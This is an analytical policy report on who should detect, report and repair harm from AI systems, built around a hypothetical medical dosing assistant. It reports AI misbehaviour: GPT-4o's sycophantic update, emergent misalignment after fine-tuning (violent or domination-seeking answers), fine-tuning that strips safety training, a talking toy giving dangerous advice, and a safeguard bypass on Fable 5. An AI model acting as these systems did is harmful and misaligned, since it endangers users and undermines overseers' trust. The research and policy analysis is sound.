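Since no party sees everything, several researchers have proposed ways to combine what each one knows. In 2024, before the reporting duties for model developers applied in the EU or California, Stein and colleagues suggested that governments link data on how people use AI with data on the harm that follows. Hosts would report how much AI is used in each industry and region. Application providers would report what people use their products for and how far those products can act through other software. Governments would compare this information with incident reports and surveys of the people affected.

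Regulators could use these figures as drug regulators use sales figures, to tell whether an assistant with many reports is more dangerous or just more widely used. The main objection is that competitors could use figures by industry to see where a company is selling well and where nobody is selling yet. Voluntary schemes would also give a biased picture if only the most cooperative companies took part.

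Stein and colleagues suggested Britain's statistics office, which already receives aggregated data from payment companies, as a possible model. Governments have since adopted their proposal for incident reporting but not for usage reporting. The AI Act and SB 53 require incident reports, but they do not give regulators regular figures on how often people use a model for a particular purpose.

### Reports from the people affected

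Users can find faults that the developer's tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users so readily that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to follow long conversations with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response to those accounts. The problem was harder to fix, but they also suspect that scattered personal stories put less pressure on the company than thousands of posts about one obvious fault.

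A wrong dose of a blood thinner is unlikely to attract wide attention, so Dai and colleagues propose permanent channels for reporting bad experiences with a particular system. Each channel's operator would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. They know of no such public scheme in widespread use for AI. Their closest existing example is the US reporting system for vaccines, whose staff check whether a reaction appears more often than expected. Soon after COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation, and later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that a routine breakdown by age and sex would have revealed this sooner.

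Forwarding reports is not enough unless someone also compares them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank or lender to the company concerned, which must respond. This resembles a relay duty, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the data.

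It also matters who runs the reporting scheme. A company that runs the AI product knows when it changed the model and can correct it, but it may restrict the scheme or ignore unwelcome results. An independent body can attract publicity and apply legal pressure, but it often knows only what the reports contain. A hospital is between the two. It cannot alter the product, but the supplier will probably read its complaints because it is a customer. Dai and colleagues describe one hospital system that collects doctors' comments on an AI tool for writing medical notes, along with the original text and the doctors' edits. If a pattern emerged, such as repeated mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could tell both the supplier and its own staff.

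The same method would suit the dosing assistant. Whenever a pharmacist corrected a suggested dose, the system could save the correction and send it to the software firm. These corrections are near misses, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes, and they would far outnumber bleeds. Patients could add little unless someone told them that software had suggested the dose. Some people will also report more readily than others, so the number of reports won't reliably show the number of errors.

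### Access to logs

Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Business systems commonly record the question and the answer but omit the model's version, its full instructions, its settings or the documents it used. If the developer has since replaced the model, nobody may be able to reconstruct how the answer was produced.

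A law could require each hospital record to include the product version and a reference number that the host also keeps. The hospital could then report a bleed with that number, and the developer could find the version without receiving the patient's whole file. The cost would probably be modest, because software firms already keep similar identifiers to trace technical faults.

The companies must also keep the records long enough. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, the median gap between the start of the harm and the incident's listed date was 117 days among incidents with both dates, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days. The listed dates show when incidents became public, and some companies surely knew earlier. But if investigations take anywhere near as long to begin, a host that deletes exchanges after 30 days will have destroyed the evidence in more than half of cases.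 The AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers of high-risk systems would cover at least half, but not the slowest quarter. Longer storage increases the privacy risk, so it makes sense to keep version numbers and settings for years and the patient's details for a shorter time.

Outside investigators usually need the company's permission to investigate. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. Their report revealed much about the models' behaviour but could not establish what the company knew and when.

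### Reports under the 2026 laws

Counts of official reports would show more directly who notices harm, but neither California nor the EU had published any by early December 2026. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential state portal where developers and members of the public can both file reports. The text of the law on Counsel Stack exempts the incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot count them for themselves.

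Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the first annual report lists few incidents, it may be hard to tell why. Few may have occurred, most may have fallen below the law's high threshold as the Hugging Face break-in did, or developers may have failed to notice or report them.

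Pressure to collect more information is growing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists things California still needs to secure, including sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government. It also says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York. A week later, the state's own recommendations called for wider incident reporting and for independent testing of models throughout development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These rules would apply to AI companies, so they should reveal more escapes from test environments, but they will reveal few wrong doses unless hospitals or patients report them too.

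### Which allocation the evidence favours

The deployer should make the first report of harm to identifiable people, because it is usually the only organisation that sees the outcome. It should have to report a reasonable suspicion that the software was at fault, since a single deployer, such as a hospital, will seldom have enough cases to prove it. Doctors fail to report most drug reactions, so staff and patients also need a way to report harm without going through the hospital's management.

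The application provider is the best choice to routinely monitor a product such as the dosing assistant. It can see the product's answers across all its customers, it knows what a good answer looks like, and it has contracts with the hospitals. The AI Act already gives it this duty for high-risk systems, but the law should also require hospitals to report outcomes to the provider.

Model developers should monitor what they alone can see, including their own tests, misuse across customers' accounts, and changes in a model's behaviour after an update. They can't realistically be expected to discover individual medical errors, but they should have to accept reports of such errors and compare reports from different products. A regulator should also compare these reports, because a developer has reasons to overlook a pattern that reflects badly on its model, and the developer of an open-weight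 model may have few resources or no longer exist.

This is closest to a division by statute. The deployer-first view is right that deployers are the first to see most harm to individuals, but it provides no way to combine small numbers of cases from many hospitals. The developer-first view is more convincing for dangerous behaviour during a developer's own tests, although even there a victim may notice first. Contracts do worst, since the standard terms do not require customers to report injuries.

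The case for this allocation rests more on what each company can observe than on measurements of what companies have noticed. It could change as automated checks improve. If a model could reliably recognise a dangerous dose from the question and answer alone, the software firm or the host could detect many errors before a patient was hurt, and the law could depend less on hospitals to report them. Someone would have to keep the records, or run the check before deleting them.

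## Who can repair the harm

Once a hospital has traced a bleed to the dosing assistant, somebody must correct the product or the model. Supporters of developer-first rules argue that one correction to a hosted model can reach many products. Supporters of deployer-first rules can answer that many faults begin in the product, and that a customer's fine-tuning may undo the developer's work. Researchers have tested whether fine-tuning has this effect, and several companies have had to repair or withdraw AI systems in public.

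### The repairs open to each party

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the steps a developer can take after release into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks from hosted models. The table also covers ordinary harms and adds the repairs that downstream parties can make. Its speeds are rough estimates for a company that already knows what is wrong.

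| Repair | Who can make it | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the product | Deployer | Minutes to hours | One organisation | Staff need another way to do the work |
| Warn users | Any company that knows of the fault | Hours to days | Whoever reads the warning | People start to ignore frequent warnings |
| Change the system instructions | Application provider | Hours | All users of the product | Other answers may change too |
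| Add a filter | Application provider or host | Days to weeks | All users of the product or hosted model | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Restrict features or access | Host | Hours | The customers it selects | Legitimate users lose functions |
| Return to an earlier version | Whoever runs the model | About a day | All users of that copy | Loses improvements made since |
| Retrain the model | Model developer or modifier | Weeks or longer | Whoever moves to the new version | May change behaviour elsewhere |
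| Suspend a customer | Host | Hours | All users of that customer's products | The products may stop working |
| Withdraw the product | Application provider | Hours to days | New buyers, and existing users if it runs online | Users lose the product |
| Withdraw the model | Host | Hours | Every product that uses the hosted model | Breaks those products |

The fastest repairs are mostly the crudest. The software firm could instruct the assistant to check kidney function before suggesting any dose, and every hospital would have the change within hours. But a language model does not always follow its instructions. A filter that compares each dose with a fixed limit is more dependable, if the firm has set the right limits. Only retraining can remove the error from the weights, and it may introduce new errors.

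A developer can also exempt some customers from a restriction. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, people misuse a model to run automated agents, and its developer limits requests per hour for everyone except customers such as emergency services. A hospital would benefit from such an exemption, but the developer would have to know in advance that the hospital depended on its model, perhaps through another firm's product.

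### Correcting hosted models and open copies

The developer of a hosted model can replace the weights on the server, and every product built on the model will use the new weights from the next request on.

When a developer corrects a model, downstream firms still have instructions, filters and tests designed around the old one. The corrected model might write "mg" where the old one wrote "milligrams", and a hospital's software might then fail to read the dose. The corrected model might also be so cautious that it refuses to suggest doses at all. Developers therefore often let business customers stay on a dated version of a model for a while. This protects products from sudden changes, but those customers also keep the error. Fine-tuned versions keep it too, until somebody repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected weights.

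The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that other people hold. It can only stop offering the faulty version, publish a corrected one and warn the users it knows about. People have built further models from many of these copies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". A regulator could ask download sites and cloud companies to remove a dangerous model, which would reduce its use but leave private copies running.

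Open weights help with repair because a firm can change its own copy of the model without anyone's permission, and no supplier can switch that copy off overnight. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a safety patch that an organisation can apply to a fine-tuned model without retraining it. The organisation still has to notice that the model needs a patch, which is difficult if whoever fine-tuned it published little about the process.

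### Whether safety training survives fine-tuning

A developer's correction lasts only if customers' later changes to the model don't undo it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmful data could undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken it, though less. Safeguards at the time checked a model's behavior in use but did not cover the risk of letting customers retrain it.

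A host can screen its customers' training data for harmful content, but this will not catch all the data that can make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety, and notes that such examples can pass the screening.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

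The 20% figure overstates how often it happens. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one that began, "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. Only two of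 the 12 models became misaligned in both runs of the experiment, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were generally more susceptible, which is a concern because firms often want to build on the most capable models.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But to stop at the right point, the modifier needs copies of the model from different stages of training. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get these for GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI, so they made each training step much smaller instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment. A modifier may therefore know how to avoid the damage but depend on the host for the access needed to do so.

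Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt how robust these results are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they repeatedly made models misaligned and then tried to correct them. They reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data could quickly restore a misaligned model, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A company that has damaged a model's safety should therefore not assume that a little more training will restore it.

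The type of damage also varies with the fine-tuning data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in fine-tuned models and in matched versions trained on harmless data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. A test for one of these problems could miss the other.

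### Tests of medical models

The software firm in the dosing example fine-tunes on medical data, and researchers have now run several direct tests of this kind of fine-tuning. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. A standard Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. For three medical models of the same size, also based on Llama 3.1, the rates were 4.8%, 23.9% and, for UltraMedical, 61.2%.

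Many of the questions concerned deliberate harm, such as poisoning someone secretly, so the results are better evidence of whether a model would help a poisoner than of whether it would give a kidney patient the right dose. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is closer to the dosing example, because it examined how models handle contradictions that matter for a patient's safety. It compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version of the same model. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure, in one case by 83%.

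However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning consistently made UltraMedical models safer, although it made three other medical models less safe. UltraMedical was therefore the best example of safe fine-tuning in this study and the worst in another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain such conflicts. It found that conclusions about fine-tuning can change depending on which questions and which judge are used. Fine-tuned models also sometimes give incoherent answers, which automated judges cannot rate reliably.

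So nobody can say how much safety a typical medical model loses. But the loss can be very large, and the original model's test results do not predict it.

### Who should test a modified model again

Whoever modifies a model should do most of the retesting, because they know what data they used, what the new version is for and when it is ready. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for each release, with a notice that its results apply only to that version. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations. Fine-tuning almost never reaches the EU's compute threshold for modifiers, so a duty to retest would need a different trigger, such as high-risk use of the modified model.

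The developer should supply its tests and the original model's scores. Without them, a firm that finds 5% of answers unsafe cannot tell whether its own fine-tuning is to blame. Small differences in scores are also hard to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that would be four bad answers before fine-tuning and nine after, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also notes that the more sensitive methods of detecting such changes require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have.

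A small firm may be unable to judge a thousand medical answers. For hosted models, the host could run a standard set of safety tests on every fine-tuned version before the customer uses it, since it already has both the original and the fine-tuned version on its servers. The software firm would then need to test only what is specific to dosing. When a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computers, there is no host to run these tests.

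The host should also announce its own updates to a model, and the firm should repeat its tests before moving to the new version.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

The Singapore company FoloToy sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma, which used GPT-4o by default. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, described disturbing conversations with AI toys, including Kumma, which told testers how to light matches and discussed sexual fetishes with them (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The report came out on 13 November (Malay Mail, 2025), and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models one day later, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma but soon stopped selling all its products (Landymore, in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is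 Caught*).

An outside group had found a problem that both companies had either missed or left alone. Once it was public, OpenAI, the developer, acted quickly. Its suspension could affect bears that families had already bought, unlike a halt to new sales. But OpenAI could stop only its own models, and Kumma's owners could choose among several. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that some of the dangerous answers, including where to find knives and pills, came from tests with a model from the French company Mistral.

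FoloToy resumed sales in late November after about a week of safety work. Landymore found two of OpenAI's newer models among the options for the bear, while AFP reported that the bear now used a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had restored access. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about fetishes, so the toy maker's changes seem to have worked on those points. The cause of the earlier failures is less clear. A February 2026 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026) still included questions to FoloToy about why its safeguards had failed and how it had updated them.

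Suspension is a weak remedy if a customer can sign up again or go to another developer. PIRG later tested how five developers vet new customers. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. On three of the platforms, the testers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear in less than 15 minutes each.

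### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly a developer can repair its own product. The update made ChatGPT agree too readily with its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from user feedback and the company's own monitoring. Late that night, it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

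Only OpenAI could have made this repair, and it did so less than a week after the first release. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same central control that allowed a fast repair had also spread the fault to a huge number of people within two days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for excessive agreement, and it released the update because its automated tests and a small trial with users had gone well.

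The case was unusually easy for two reasons. OpenAI ran both the product and the model, so it heard from users directly and no other firm had to adapt. It also had a recent version that worked better. If the wrong dose had been in the weights since the original training, the developer would have no sound version to return to.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, businesses lost access to two Anthropic models, although their own products were not at fault. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model.

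The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the method was narrow, that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that nobody had shown the company any harmful result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these objections, but the government never published a specific national-security finding.

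Anthropic received the order at 5:21pm Eastern Time. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending the model a test message about every minute, lost access at 9:59pm, just over four and a half hours later. He received an error message with instructions to use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the system did not redirect his request. A product that relied on Fable 5 would presumably have failed in the same way until somebody changed its settings. If the dosing assistant had relied on Fable 5, the firm would have had to choose between leaving hospitals without the assistant and switching to a model it had not tested for dosing.

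The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, so some customers got back a less useful model. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July, while customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

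Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few firms can have come to depend on it. Microsoft had likewise shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, before many products relied on either. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would do much more damage. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them, and warned that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths. They recommended that developers arrange fallbacks for customers in advance and make clear in contracts that they might restrict or withdraw a model.

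### Legal powers to halt a system

The June order was based on export controls because the United States has no law designed to stop an AI system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop button is useless unless the law settles who may press it, what evidence they need and whose knowledge counts. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may restart.

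Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents from a public database, using language models from two rival companies to classify each one independently. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis involved no stop, though a stop was not necessarily possible in all of those cases. Where one had been possible, what was missing depended on the system. In cases such as fraud or biased risk scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority. With vehicles and robots, the technical means were mostly missing. Classifying the incidents required judging what might have happened, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentage.

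The EU has gone further than most. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and deployers will have to suspend a system that they have reason to think is dangerous. Perez complains that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when use may resume. The complaint about who may order one seems too strong, because national authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system under Article 79, and the Commission can ask a model developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. The complaint about resuming use is fairer, because a hospital that suspends the dosing assistant will need to know whether it can rely on the firm's word that the fault is gone or must wait for the authority.

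In an executive order of June 2026, the US president explicitly declined to create a mandatory approval process for new models. State laws require reports and assessments but give nobody the power to halt a running system. Members of Congress have proposed such powers in the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 and later in the SAFE AI Act.

People may not stop a system even when they clearly have the power to. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where an escalator trapped a man's clothing. Passengers walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A nurse who distrusts the dosing assistant may hesitate longer, since the danger is less visible and the hospital may have no other quick way to check doses. The hospital group should therefore tell staff in advance who may switch the assistant off and what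 to use instead.

### Dividing the repairs

The deployer should have the first duty to stop using a product that seems dangerous. The application provider should then repair the product and retest it, even if the fault began in the original weights.

The developer-first view is stronger on repair than on detection. If a fault is in the weights of a hosted model, the law should require the developer to correct it or explain why it will not. Except in an emergency, the developer should give customers notice and time to test the new version. Withdrawing a model at a few hours' notice may cause more harm than the fault would have, so the developer should agree beforehand on a fallback with customers such as hospitals.

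The developer of an open-weight model should have to warn users, stop distributing the faulty version and publish a correction if it can. A law that also required it to recall every copy would repeat the mistake in US generic drug law, which gave companies a duty to warn but no power to change the label.

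## How a duty on one party changes the effort of the others

If a law requires hospitals and software firms to make medical AI safe, the company that trained the model may do less safety work itself. Or it may do more, because customers who must meet a legal standard may pay extra for a safer model. Such a law would work much better if the developer does more. Two recent economic models of the developer's choice make different predictions about the effect of weak rules for downstream firms.

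### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a model developer and a "specialist", a firm that adapts the model for one field, like the software firm in the dosing example. The companies move in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
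2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings its safety to some level.
4. The specialist adapts the model and may raise its safety further.

The developer can predict how the specialist will respond and plans accordingly. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. The cost of each company's contribution rises with the square of that contribution, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. Suppose the developer brings safety to *x*, the specialist raises it to *y*, the cost and revenue parameters all equal 1, and the companies share revenue equally. The developer earns *y*/2 − *x*², and the specialist earns *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)².

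With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, because adding more would cost it more than it brought in. The developer also contributes 0.25, for the same reason. Safety reaches 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, slightly below the level the companies already reach voluntarily. The developer can now invest nothing, because the specialist must still reach 0.49. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist has to make the entire safety investment and earns only 0.0049, which is still better than withdrawing.

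The table applies the same formulas to several possible rules.

| Floor | Developer brings safety to | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
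| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the floor of 0.49, safety falls by only 2%, but the specialist loses 97% of its profit, so the main effect is to shift the burden to the specialist. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in this example, and the loss reaches almost a quarter just above 0.375. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it acts as it would without the rule.

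### How general the result is

Theorem 3.1 in the original version of the paper extends the example to all values of the cost and revenue parameters, and to any split that gives both companies some of the revenue. In each case, the product becomes less safe under some floor that applies only to the specialist and is set below the level of safety the companies would reach without a rule.

In the proof, the rule gives the developer one new option, which is to do less while the specialist does exactly the legal minimum. When that minimum is just below the unregulated level, the developer loses almost no revenue by doing this and saves a substantial part of its costs. Any outcome in which the specialist does more than the minimum was already available without the rule, so it gives the developer no reason to change its plans.

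In a June 2025 revision of the paper, Laufer and colleagues proved a similar result for products judged on both safety and performance. It holds if the companies would invest in both without a rule, and if improving one does not raise the cost of improving the other too much. They also found that a minimum safety standard for the developer alone never makes the product less safe.

PNAS published the work in July 2026. Yildirim's (2026) headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than the theorem, which concerns weak rules for downstream firms and finds that only some of them backfire. Laufer himself notes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law. He compares the mechanism to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their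 suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

How the companies share revenue affects who loses. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the 0.49 example, the companies know about the floor when they bargain, and they choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer takes about 88% of the revenue, brings safety to 0.245 and earns 0.370. The two companies still do equal work, but the specialist earns nothing.

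The simple game has one specialist, but a general-purpose model has many customers, and a law may cover only a few of them. Suppose the developer serves ten identical specialists and its costs are ten times as high, so that every product still reaches 0.50 without a rule. If a rule sets a floor of 0.49 for one specialist, the developer does best to cut its contribution from 0.25 to 0.225. The regulated product falls to 0.49 and the other nine fall to 0.475, so the rule does more damage to the products it doesn't cover. However, the cut raises the developer's profit by less than 0.1%, so a slight concern for its reputation would be enough to prevent it.

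### Floors for both companies

With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without a rule. The companies could not rely on a voluntary promise to do the same. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25, but only 0.25 by raising safety to 1 as promised. The developer would foresee this and not reach 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it lets each company count on the other, and they suggest this may be why some firms ask for it.

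A strict floor for the specialist alone can also bring safety to 1, as the table shows, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. In this example, adding a floor for the developer changes who pays but not final safety. Who pays still matters, because a software firm with no profit might leave the market at the first unexpected cost, and its hospitals would lose the product.

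### A model with competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells several competing firms access to its model. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes with the others for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. The developer does not pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer of them.

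Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples a company collects. Each additional example reduces accidents, but by less than the one before. Researchers have found this pattern, which they call a scaling law, in other kinds of AI training. A firm's own examples are more useful to it than the developer's general ones. If the developer has *n* examples and a firm adds *k*, the firm's product is as safe as if it had *k* + *n*^ρ examples of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 160,000 general examples improve safety as much as 400 of the firm's own.

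Each firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Suppose a firm reaches this point at a total of 1,000 examples. If the developer's work is worth 400 examples, the firm collects the other 600. If the developer does less, the firm collects more to reach the same total. A legal minimum of 900 for the total therefore has no effect. A minimum of 1,200 makes the product safer, and Tsoy proves that it never causes the developer to do less.

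A minimum standard for the developer cannot reduce final safety in this model either, but it might not increase it. If a law raised the value of the developer's work from 400 to 700, the firm would cut its own examples from 600 to 300, leaving the total at 1,000 and the product no safer. Safety improves only if the developer's work alone is worth more than 1,000. The firms' response is a problem for developer-first rules, much as the developer's response in Laufer and colleagues' model is a problem for deployer-first rules.

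The developer may also invest too little to maximise the industry's total profit. An improvement to the model helps every firm that uses it, but each firm bargains separately and pays for only part of its own benefit. No single firm has enough reason to pay for more safety training, even though the firms together might be willing to. Competition has the opposite effect on the firms' own safety spending. A firm that reduces its accident costs can take sales from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry.

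The developer also invests more in safety if it charges a fixed subscription than if it charges for each unit of text processed, because it earns more from each improvement under a subscription.

Tsoy also considers laws that make the developer liable for accidents. If the law only transfers part of the firms' existing liability, safety and profits stay the same, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. If the liability is new, the companies have more reason to prevent accidents but profit less from using AI, and either effect can be larger. Both results assume that the companies negotiate over the firm's safety work as well as the fee. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms leave little room for that, so the results probably apply better to a large hospital group's contract than to a small software firm's.

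### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring effect to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The cost assumptions seem to matter most for weak rules. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so without a rule, a developer that did nothing would end up with a much less safe product and less revenue. A floor protects the developer from this loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a weak floor gives the developer nothing to exploit. Competition affects how safe the firms want their products to be, but a single firm with the same kind of costs would also make up the shortfall.

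The effect of a strict rule also depends on when the companies agree on the fee. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, they settle their shares before the developer invests, and the shares do not depend on how much work the developer later leaves to the specialist. With equal shares, a floor of 0.6 for the specialist raises final safety to 0.6 but reduces the developer's contribution from 0.25 to about 0.05. In Tsoy's model, the companies bargain after the developer has invested. A downstream firm that faces a large bill for safety work will pay less for access, so the developer bears part of the cost of the work it left undone.

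Which of the two models fits better may depend on the fault. If a language model lacks information about kidney disease, the software firm can add examples or a filter until the assistant is good enough, as Tsoy assumes. But the firm cannot make up for a weakness it cannot detect, such as an error in training data that only the developer has seen. In that case the firm will not do more when the developer does less, which is closer to how the specialist behaves in Laufer and colleagues' model. Neither model describes real pricing well, since many small customers pay a listed price without bargaining.

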